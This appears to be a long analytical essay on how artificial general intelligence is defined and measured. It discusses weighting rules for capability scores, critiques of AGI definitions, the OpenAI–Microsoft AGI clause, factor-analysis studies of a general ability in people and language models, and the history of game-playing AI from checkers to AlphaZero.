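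Each rule suits a different need. If a score is the percentage chance that a system completes a job needing that ability, someone with ten separate jobs, one for each domain, can expect A to finish 8.2 of them and B to finish 7.5, so the arithmetic mean is the right guide. If those ten domains are instead steps in a single job, and every step has to work, A would finish the job 1 per cent of the time and B about 5.6 per cent. The geometric mean also ranks B above A. The minimum suits a buyer who cannot tolerate a bad failure in any domain.

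Engineers can find out how abilities combine in a particular job. But they can't learn from testing A and B which jobs a general machine is for, or whether a person will be available to cover A's two weak domains. Those are facts about the people who want the machine, like how much the cargo's sender valued an hour.

The choice of mean greatly changes real scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the same family of means to the figures from Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 gets 58 on Fourati's arithmetic mean (one point more than in the table above), 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harmonic mean. Fourati argues that strength in one ability shouldn't make up for a lack of another, because human abilities depend on each other and complex systems are often only as good as their weakest part.

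GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on one substituted value. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a millionth of full marks. Replacing it with 1 per cent would have given about 39. Fourati also imagines a later model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 per cent for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be just 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would be about 55.

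Fourati's preferred index averages $M_p$ over every $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati supports the index by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because a model's score on a set of puzzles depends on how hard the makers chose to make them.

The choice of mean doesn't affect what counts as AGI, however, because Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass mark at 100 in every domain, which gives a total of 100 on every mean and under any weights. They need weights only to measure how close a failing system came. But a builder needs that measure to tell whether a partial design is progress, and two builders with different weights would reasonably work on different things. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 per cent and still have no memory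 storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for its tested theory and precise reference group. It also treats the weighting and the rule for certifying a system as discretionary choices that evaluators must disclose. Requiring disclosure seems right, since nobody can derive the weights from the theory.

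### Google DeepMind's profile

Google DeepMind's later framework drops the total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties:

- perception;
- generation (producing speech, text or actions);
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking);
- executive functions, such as planning;
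- problem solving;
- social cognition.

Their test conditions are more careful than those of the earlier definitions. Testers would keep the questions private, vary their format, and have an independent party audit the questions and results. A representative sample of adults who had at least finished upper secondary school would do the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of these adults that it outperformed.

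Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles: below the human median on at least one faculty, above the median on all ten, and at the 99th percentile on all ten. They don't say which would count as AGI. Most people would not fit the second profile. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer are above it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would be.

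The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is strict in the same way. They explain that a score of 100 per cent means having mastered everything on the list, which plenty of well-educated adults presumably haven't. It's reasonable to ask a machine for more than a typical person can do, but "human-level" is a misleading name for that pass mark.

The framework is a good plan for a specification, but nobody can yet test a system against all of it, mainly because tests are missing. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, four of the ten faculties. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build the evaluations.

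On tools, Burnell and colleagues take the opposite view to Hendrycks and colleagues. They would test a whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may not be separable. They admit that this is awkward. It's a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Still, the Army took the same approach when it bought its aeroplane, testing the machine it would receive.

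They also leave creativity off the list, because people disagree about which new ideas are good, though they include related abilities such as cognitive flexibility. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of their company, had said a month earlier that he expects AGI to coincide with "true creativity", including the ability to think of the right scientific questions. A system could therefore reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties and still not be what Hassabis means by AGI.

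### Feasible, consistent and assessable

Goldfeder and colleagues reject every earlier definition they examine. They sort the definitions by whether a machine has to do tasks or be able to learn them, and by scope (anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do). They then check whether each definition is feasible in principle, consistent (if it claims generality, it has to be general) and assessable. They give only one reason for each rejection, though they say some definitions fail for several.

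| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| Hassabis's "pretty much any cognitive task" people can do | Not consistent | Covers only people's tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Not consistent | Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, credited to Morris and colleagues | Not consistent | Covers only work with economic value |
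| The same words, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |
| A wide range of tasks at human level or above, from Morris and colleagues | Not feasible | Would take infinite resources |
| Universal intelligence | Not feasible | Would take infinite resources |

Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's definition twice, with different verdicts. Both verdicts can be right, since a definition can fail in two ways, but they show how loosely the criteria are applied. The four "not consistent" verdicts are mostly about the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "human-level AI", the complaint would no longer apply, even though the test would be the same. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and answer that semantics matter when a whole field is choosing its goal, because people who think humans are general will aim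 too narrowly, at copying humans. That may be a good reason to choose another goal, but it doesn't make this one harder to test. The verdict on Morris and colleagues looks wrong, because "a wide range" isn't an infinite range, and people reach human level on a wide range of tasks with finite resources.

In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They don't expect one machine to be best at everything, and they write that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry.

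An advantage of measuring how fast a system learns is that its builder can't prepare it for an unannounced task. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but Chollet corrects for what a system already knew and had practised, which a measure of speed alone doesn't do. If a company had secretly trained its system on the test task, the system would therefore appear to learn faster than the others.

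Their proposal does reasonably well on two of their own criteria. It passes on consistency because it doesn't claim to be general. It's feasible only if we read it loosely, since a literal reading would require a machine to do better than a careful person at noughts and crosses, which is impossible because a careful person never loses.

The paper's definition is hard to test because it leaves key terms open. The paper sometimes describes the scope as "anything important" that people can do, and its formal definition limits tasks outside the human range to those that "have utility". It acknowledges that it doesn't define utility or explain how to determine which tasks are important. It mentions economic value and societal agreement as options, and calls the choice "largely orthogonal" to its argument.

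Which of two systems learns faster can depend on how the test combines their times on different tasks. Suppose system X learns to transcribe medical notes in 1 hour and to run a warehouse in 500 hours, while system Y takes 10 hours and 100 hours. Y learns faster by the arithmetic mean (55 hours against about 250), but X learns faster by the geometric mean (22 against 32). The result also depends on how much weight the test gives to running a warehouse.

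"Anything important" also covers an ever-growing set of tasks, which was their objection to OpenAI's sentence. A tester could sample tasks at random, but would need a weighted list to sample from, and with such a list OpenAI's sentence could be assessed too. So "anything important" fails their test until somebody decides which tasks are important, and after that several of the rejected definitions would do about as well.

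### The case for dropping the goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that better definitions would be enough. They want researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field, and they describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use one word for different goals and think they agree.
- Vague concepts lead to bad science, including claims that no experiment could refute.
- Researchers present choices about which abilities matter as purely technical.
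- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals people pursue.
- Developers call a tool general and so put off deciding what it's for.
- The communities that AI affects, and experts from other fields, have little say in the goals.

One of their examples of bad science is a paper that presented a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". To illustrate the role of luck and fashion, they cite the decades when researchers neglected neural networks while industry invested in expert systems. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals by many routes, and that more people help choose the goals.

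One possible reply is that fields often progress towards goals that nobody has stated precisely. Doctors don't agree on a definition of health, yet medicine has improved enormously. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly agree. They accept that contested concepts aren't always a problem, and cite the view that disagreement about what privacy means is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. The history of flight also supports this reply, since the Army wrote its specification four years after the Wright brothers first flew.

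But medicine and flight also had precise targets within the loose one. People could count deaths from smallpox without defining health, and the Wrights measured the lift of small model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901, long before anyone offered to buy an aeroplane. These examples show that researchers can make progress under a loose goal when they have specific ones to work on, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. They don't show that anyone could have measured how near medicine was to "health".

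Their own suggestion for an overarching goal, if the field needs one, is to support and benefit human beings. This is an even looser specification than AGI. They would presumably answer that there are established ways to find out whether a particular tool meets its users' needs, but those are specific targets under a loose goal, and researchers could set such targets for AGI too. They concede that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. Their stronger argument is that if nobody knows which approach is best, putting most of the computing power into one of them is risky, even if the goal is well defined.

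### A definition in a contract

A loose goal causes more trouble when money depends on whether someone has reached it. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and the partnership came to include an "AGI clause". The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) explains that the clause could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI created AGI as defined in its charter. The gaps in that definition therefore became gaps in the contract. OpenAI stood to gain from a lenient reading of "most economically valuable work", and Microsoft from a strict one.

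OpenAI and Microsoft also seem to have tried a numerical target. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports from December 2024 that the two companies had signed an agreement in 2023 under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants can measure and check profit, so this is much closer to an engineering target than the charter is. But profit doesn't measure general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. A laboratory could also build a machine with every human ability and make no profit, if competitors had one too and drove the price down.

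In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel, like a jury, can settle a dispute without a measurement, but it gives a builder little guidance beforehand unless it publishes its criteria.

That arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced new terms without the AGI clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Both terms had depended on a definition of AGI, which the new deal replaces with dates. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", and no longer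 had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

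## Statistical evidence for a single general ability

If all mental abilities rose and fell together, the choice of weights in a test of general intelligence would hardly matter, because any positive weights would rank systems in nearly the same order. People's abilities do rise and fall together to some extent, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, g, was the reason. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that two scores have no linear relation and 1 means that either score determines the other.

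### How one factor summarises many tests

To find g, a psychologist gives many people the same tests and rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Suppose there are $p$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$. The weights are then equal, the component has a variance of $1+(p-1)r$, and its share of the total variance is

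$$\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}.$$

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, the first principal component accounts for $(1+9\times 0.3)/10$, or 37 per cent, of the total variance. Each of the other nine components accounts for 7 per cent.

It stands out more than such weak correlations might lead us to expect. At 0.3, a person's score on one test accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in another. But ten completely unrelated tests would still give each component 10 per cent, and short batteries of tests give higher figures than long ones. Five tests at 0.3 give 44 per cent, and a hundred give 31. In real samples of people, the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent. (Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, separates the variance that tests share from the variance peculiar to each, and some studies report a percentage of the shared variance only.)

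### Three mechanisms behind the same correlations

The calculation of g uses only the correlations, whatever produced them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric g, which is the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that causes it. Spearman thought of this capacity as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have suggested processing speed or a particular brain network. But two well-known models produce the regularity without any such capacity.

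Godfrey Thomson proposed the sampling model in 1916. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small independent elements, each test uses a random 300 of them, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the elements in it. Any two tests then share about 90 elements, so their correlation is about 90/300, or 0.3, and the first component of ten such tests accounts for about 37 per cent of the variance. But the chance that a given element is in all ten tests is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million, so the ten tests almost certainly have no element common to them all.

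The mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is about growth. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another develop, as reading teaches a child new words and knowing more words makes reading easier. In a simple version, each ability ends up at

$$x_i = K_i + m\sum_{j\ne i}x_j,$$

where $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone and $m$ is the help it gets from each of the others. With ten abilities, independent and equally variable $K_i$, and an $m$ of just 0.06, every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.30.

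So a single cause, sampling and mutualism can all give the same 37 per cent. They would give a builder very different advice.

| Mechanism | Why two tests correlate at 0.3 | Effect of improving one thing |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | One ability supplies 30% of the variance in every test | Improving that ability raises all ten scores |
| Sampling | Any two tests share about 30% of their elements | Improving one element raises about three of the ten scores |
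| Mutualism | Each ability gains 6% of the level of every other | Raising one ability's own level by 10 points adds 10.7 to it and 1.2 to each of the others |

Krakauer notes that g predicts job performance and educational attainment well, and that independently designed test batteries give g factors that correlate above 0.95. This makes g a useful and stable summary. These findings don't favour a single cause, because under the sampling model two long batteries would each cover most of the elements that tests draw on, and so would also give nearly the same factor.

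### Extrapolating g beyond people

Pinker accepts g as a measure of intelligence in people, and in 2022 the writer Sarah Constantin used this to argue against his doubts about superintelligence. As Aaronson summarises her argument, g accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test, and it correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. She argues that g may therefore measure something that remains meaningful well above the highest human level.

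Pinker replied that g is completely irrelevant to AI. It measures differences among people, within the narrow human range. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well also have better suspension and a better sound system, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and imagining a "supervehicle" with an enormous rating doesn't help anyone design one.

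The comparison with cars is a good one. Expensive cars are presumably better in most ways because their makers spent more on every part, so the rating has a common cause. But an engineer still has to find out what to spend the money on. Pinker goes too far, though, when he says that g is one-dimensional only in the sense that anyone can extract a principal component from correlated scores. They can, but with ten tests that component could account for anything from 10 to 100 per cent of the variance, and its share has to be measured.

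He also suggests that g probably measures overall neural fitness, such as how fast signals travel and how much neural tissue there is. If so, Constantin's extrapolation makes sense for brains. A brain with faster signals and more tissue would presumably do better at most things, much as Aaronson's sped-up Einstein would. But the extrapolation applies only to something that already has the rest of a brain, so it gives little guidance about a machine designed differently.

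### A program that passed IQ tests

Pinker adds that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it would have existed since the 1970s, because a few lines of code can recall strings of digits far better than any person. Sanghi and Dowe had already made much the same point in 2003 with a program that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. The program had about 960 lines and used a list of 25,143 words. A third-year undergraduate wrote it in a quarter of a semester.

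The program recognised a few common types of question. Given a series such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it tried standard patterns until one fitted (here, each number is double the previous one minus one, so the next is 65). It used the word list to find prefixes and suffixes that would each complete several words. On types it couldn't handle, such as picking the odd one out, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average marks for random guessing. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that conventional IQ tests "are not for machines".

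An IQ test can be short because human abilities are correlated, so a person's score on a few dozen puzzles is informative about many other abilities. The student's program could do only those puzzles, so its score was not evidence of any other ability. Even among people, a vocabulary test is a poor guide to the intelligence of someone who grew up in another country and never learned the words. Before treating a machine's test scores as a sign of wider ability, we need to know whether scores on different tests are correlated in machines like it.

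### Factor studies of language models

Researchers have looked for a general ability in language models by treating each model as if it were a person taking tests. The tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI systems. Ilić and Gignac used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, and found a positive correlation between every pair, with an average of 0.73. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied models that developers hadn't yet trained to follow instructions. Krakauer used the fewest tests, five, and Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used the most, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) use scores from the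 same public leaderboard, so their results are not independent.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one factor |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% for the first component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
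| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at different settings) | 12 | 79% for the first component |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) fits the same pattern. One factor accounts for almost 70 per cent of the variance, and up to three components are larger than random data would produce.

Burnell and colleagues write that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic", and they found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and predicting text, which seems to conflict with the other studies. But the average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, a first component would account for at least 58 per cent of the variance. Their method divides this common variance among three factors that correlate with one another. One large component and several narrower abilities can describe the same data, just as psychologists put g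 above a layer of broad abilities in people. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in 60 models.

These percentages are mostly higher than the 40 to 50 per cent found in people, but that doesn't make language models more general than people. The percentages are higher partly because machines don't get tired and can be given very long tests, which makes their scores more reliable. On the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, Ilić and Gignac's average correlation fell to 0.63.

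Correlations between tests also depend on how widely the models differ in general level. Suppose that differences in general level have a variance of 9 and that each test adds its own variation with a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 0.9, and with five tests the first component accounts for 92 per cent of the variance. If we keep only models of a similar standard, so that the general variance falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the share to 60 per cent, although the models haven't changed. Public leaderboards include both very small and very large models, which raises the correlations.

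This could also explain some of the "fall" in Krakauer's title. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the change to AI companies building more specialised models. But the later models were released closer together and had higher average scores, so they may simply have differed less in overall level. A further drop to 64 per cent is based on only four models, too few to establish a second factor.

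Krakauer also removes the first component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models trade one ability for another, but most of it follows from arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing the component is like subtracting each model's average score, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A positive score on one test must then be offset by negative scores on others, which makes the average correlation about −1/4 even without trade-offs. The pairs that stay positive, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59), are more informative.

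### Scale, data, choice of tests and related models

Bigger models tend to do better at everything, which could produce a common factor by itself. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 language tasks and argues that the dominant factor, with 72 per cent of the shared variance, looks like a proxy for model size. The evidence is mixed, because size accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in the factor, and subtracting the scores that size would predict lowers the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

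Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and stretches the scores near the top and bottom of the scale, has two factors of similar importance instead of one dominant factor. However, a version that stretches the scores but leaves out size gives almost the same result, so the stretching seems to have made the difference. When Zhu stretched scores in a similar way, the first factor's part of the shared variance rose from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent.

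Newer models also tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The same kind of adjustment to Zhu's data reduced the first factor from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent of the shared variance, though the sample is so small that the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 points. Both analyses still leave a large common factor.

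For a builder, though, scale may be the most useful part of the explanation. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of similarly trained models, each tenfold increase in training computation raises the first component by about the same amount. Nobody has had a comparable way to raise g in people. Ruan's team also fitted a formula only to weaker models and used it to predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks. Programming ability was especially important in that prediction, so it didn't depend on the general component alone.

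Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but this overlap alone can't explain a common factor in their scores. Data that is identical for every model can't make some models score higher than others, and without differences in scores there is no correlation between benchmarks. Data could produce a common factor if some developers used more or better text, or if some models had already seen the questions from many benchmarks. Better text would improve real abilities, but leaked questions would raise scores without improving those abilities, which would make the factor misleading.

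The choice of tests probably matters more. Ilić and Gignac used no tests of spatial ability, and they accept that their narrow selection may have inflated their general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets the single factor it found as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

If every model in a sample scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with anything, so a researcher has to leave the test out. A study can therefore find a strong general factor among machines that all lack the same important ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing new memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

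Many public models are also modified copies of a few originals, and counting each one separately makes a sample look larger than it is. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, first by clustering and later by comparing names. They got very similar results from a larger sample of 2,415, but models with different names can still have the same origin. Zhu's check, which counted each base model only once, is more convincing. It raised the first factor to 90.2 per cent of the shared variance, so repeated models can't have created that factor.

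### Putting every model on one scale

The research organisation Epoch AI starts from the assumption of one dimension. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, using a method from a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, which, as Zhu reports, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The method assumes that model $m$ will score about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

on benchmark $b$. Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores.

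This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose $a_b$ is 1 for an easy benchmark and a hard one, and a model that took both scored 88 per cent on the easy one and 12 per cent on the hard one. Under the formula, the hard benchmark is then 4 units more difficult. If an old model scored 50 per cent on the easy benchmark and a new model scored 50 per cent on the hard one, the new model is 4 units ahead. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving each $a_b$.

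Zhu tested how well a simple average of benchmark scores predicts a model's score on a benchmark left out of the average. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tasks, the average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77 per cent of the variance. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent, though the advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods, which were less accurate overall. Release dates and model scale alone predicted 46 per cent. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models. But the eleven benchmarks always included the other three work-related ones, so the results don't establish how well academic tests alone would predict performance at work.

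### Whether a common factor is a target

Once someone has fixed the benchmarks, the test conditions and the formula, a builder can measure a general score and see whether a new model improves on the last one. But an engineering target also has a threshold, which this score lacks. People could take the same tests to provide one, but the score works like a weighted average, so a model could equal the average person by being far better at recalling facts and far worse at something else.

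A developer can also raise the score without improving much else, as the student did with IQ tests. The correlations come from existing models and may weaken if developers start training for the index. Even ordinary changes in training can affect some abilities differently from others. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models trained to follow instructions tended to do better at reasoning and worse at predicting text.

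The studies still give some support to the machine analogy. A language model that does better on one benchmark usually does better on the others, and more computing has raised scores on many benchmarks together. Success on one task is therefore decent evidence of how well a model will do on similar tasks, at least among those that benchmarks cover. Kelly and Hanson would instead lead us to expect many separate abilities that need separate work.

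Correlations between task scores don't measure how far machines are from human level, because they depend only on the differences between models. Suppose people score 100 on each of two tasks, A and B, and every model's score on B is exactly a tenth of its score on A. The correlation is then 1 and a single factor accounts for all the variance, but a model that matches people on A scores only 10 on B.

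## What narrow successes were taken to show, from chess to Go

Correlating test scores requires many systems that have been given the same tests. For most of AI's history there were only a few systems, each with its own task, so people had to reason from single successes, such as a program that proved theorems or a computer that won at chess. Some concluded that machines would master the remaining tasks too. Others looked at how the machines had succeeded and concluded that general intelligence was harder to build, or less useful, than they had thought.

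### The forecasts of Simon and Minsky

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". He expected the range of problems they could handle to grow until it matched that of the human mind. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lists Simon's predictions for the next ten years: a computer would become world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

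In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, pointed to machines that played games, learned to play them, solved abstract mathematical problems and dealt with ordinary language. Within a generation, he wrote, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". This is the machine analogy with all the past cases taken from AI. The reasoning is that because machines have managed one kind of task after another, they will manage the rest.

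Muehlhauser (2016) checked many early forecasts in their original context and thinks that people commonly exaggerate some of them. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Many in the field were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 per cent thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away.

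The successes behind the forecasts were real but small. Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program beat a former Connecticut champion. The Logic Theorist, which Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a landmark work of logic. Chess programs did worse. One at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board in 1956, but Newell, Shaw and Simon's lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

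None of these methods carried over well. Samuel's program looked some moves ahead and scored the positions it reached, but in chess the number of possible continuations grew too fast for that. Simon believed that rules of thumb like those in the Logic Theorist were the core of human problem-solving. Hao Wang then wrote a theorem-prover without such rules, and it proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon also built a General Problem Solver, which could solve the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river and others about as hard. In 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still unsolved.

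Muehlhauser recounts that during the 1970s the field turned from general problem-solvers to expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists in one subject. One of them, R1, configured orders for a computer company and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

### Deep Blue and Watson

Chess mattered so much to early researchers because they treated it as a sample of intelligence in general. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, describe an explicit faith that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". (LeCun now uses chess for almost the opposite purpose, to show how specialised people are.)

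In 1962 I. J. Good suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts at all. He guessed that a machine like a baby would cost many times more, but that going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost.

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It used Samuel's basic method, with chips designed for chess that examined about 200 million positions a second and scoring rules that its builders tuned with grandmasters' help. The same method would have worked for checkers if someone had written new scoring rules, but it did badly at Go, where a good position is hard to describe and a player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, against about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means checking about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion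 in Go.

IBM's next famous machine was Watson, which beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that IBM described Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems", and that people had hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. One IBM executive said Watson could read all the health-care texts in the world in seconds.

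Mitchell treats "read" here as an example of what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called a wishful mnemonic, a name that credits a program with the ability its makers hope it has. In 1976 McDermott advised researchers to call a routine "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND", then see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), puts Watson among the systems that excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in real settings, where conditions could differ from those in training, though he gives no figures.

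### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Instead of scoring rules written by people, it used neural networks that learned which moves to consider and who was likely to win, first from human games and then from games it played against itself. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. MuZero, which also learned Atari games, didn't need to be given the rules. AlphaGo's method therefore carried over to other tasks much further than Deep Blue's or Watson's did.

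All of these tasks are games that end in a result or a score, and a computer can play millions of them cheaply. Narayanan points out that nobody can give a system immediate and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. Chess and Go were engineering targets long before anyone programmed a computer to play them. The result is the measured quantity, the rules are the test conditions, the champion's level is the threshold, and a rating shows how far a weaker program has progressed. The record of game-playing programs is therefore good evidence about goals that somebody has specified, but much weaker evidence about other goals.

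DeepMind's researchers counted Go among "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging, and cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of charades, a game that requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Charades is easy for people but was then far harder than Go for a machine.

### Whether the remaining tasks will follow

Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so counting successes can exaggerate their progress. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel on machine translation, where a year of quick progress persuaded many researchers that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel wrote that they had solved a large number of problems, but "just the simplest ones". Over ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the research without getting a working system.

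Suppose that machines have mastered ten tasks in 40 years. If all tasks are equally hard, the next ten should take about another 40 years. If each task takes twice as long as the one before, the next ten will take about 41,000 years. The count so far is ten in both cases, so we need the dates to tell which one we are in. In the doubling case, the tenth task alone would have taken 20 of the 40 years.

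Faster computers would change that forecast, as the mathematician Seymour Papert argued in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), an angry reply to Dreyfus's claim that AI had stagnated after its early successes. Even if the programs of the time had reached the limits of their computers, Papert wrote, one could still ask what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do. He was right about chess, where Deep Blue succeeded by running an old method much faster. He also reported that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press.

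Papert also asked how Dreyfus was measuring progress, and how much progress would count against him. Early aviators built whole aeroplanes and flew them, while the engineers who worked on supersonic airliners each solved one technical problem and couldn't have built an aeroplane alone. Papert thought a field maturing in this way looks stagnant to an outsider. That's a fair reply to Dreyfus, but optimists who claim that AI is getting closer to general intelligence also need a way to measure progress.

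Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report half a century later and judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time. On that reading, his argument doesn't apply to AlphaGo, whose builders did not try to write down an expert's knowledge as rules.

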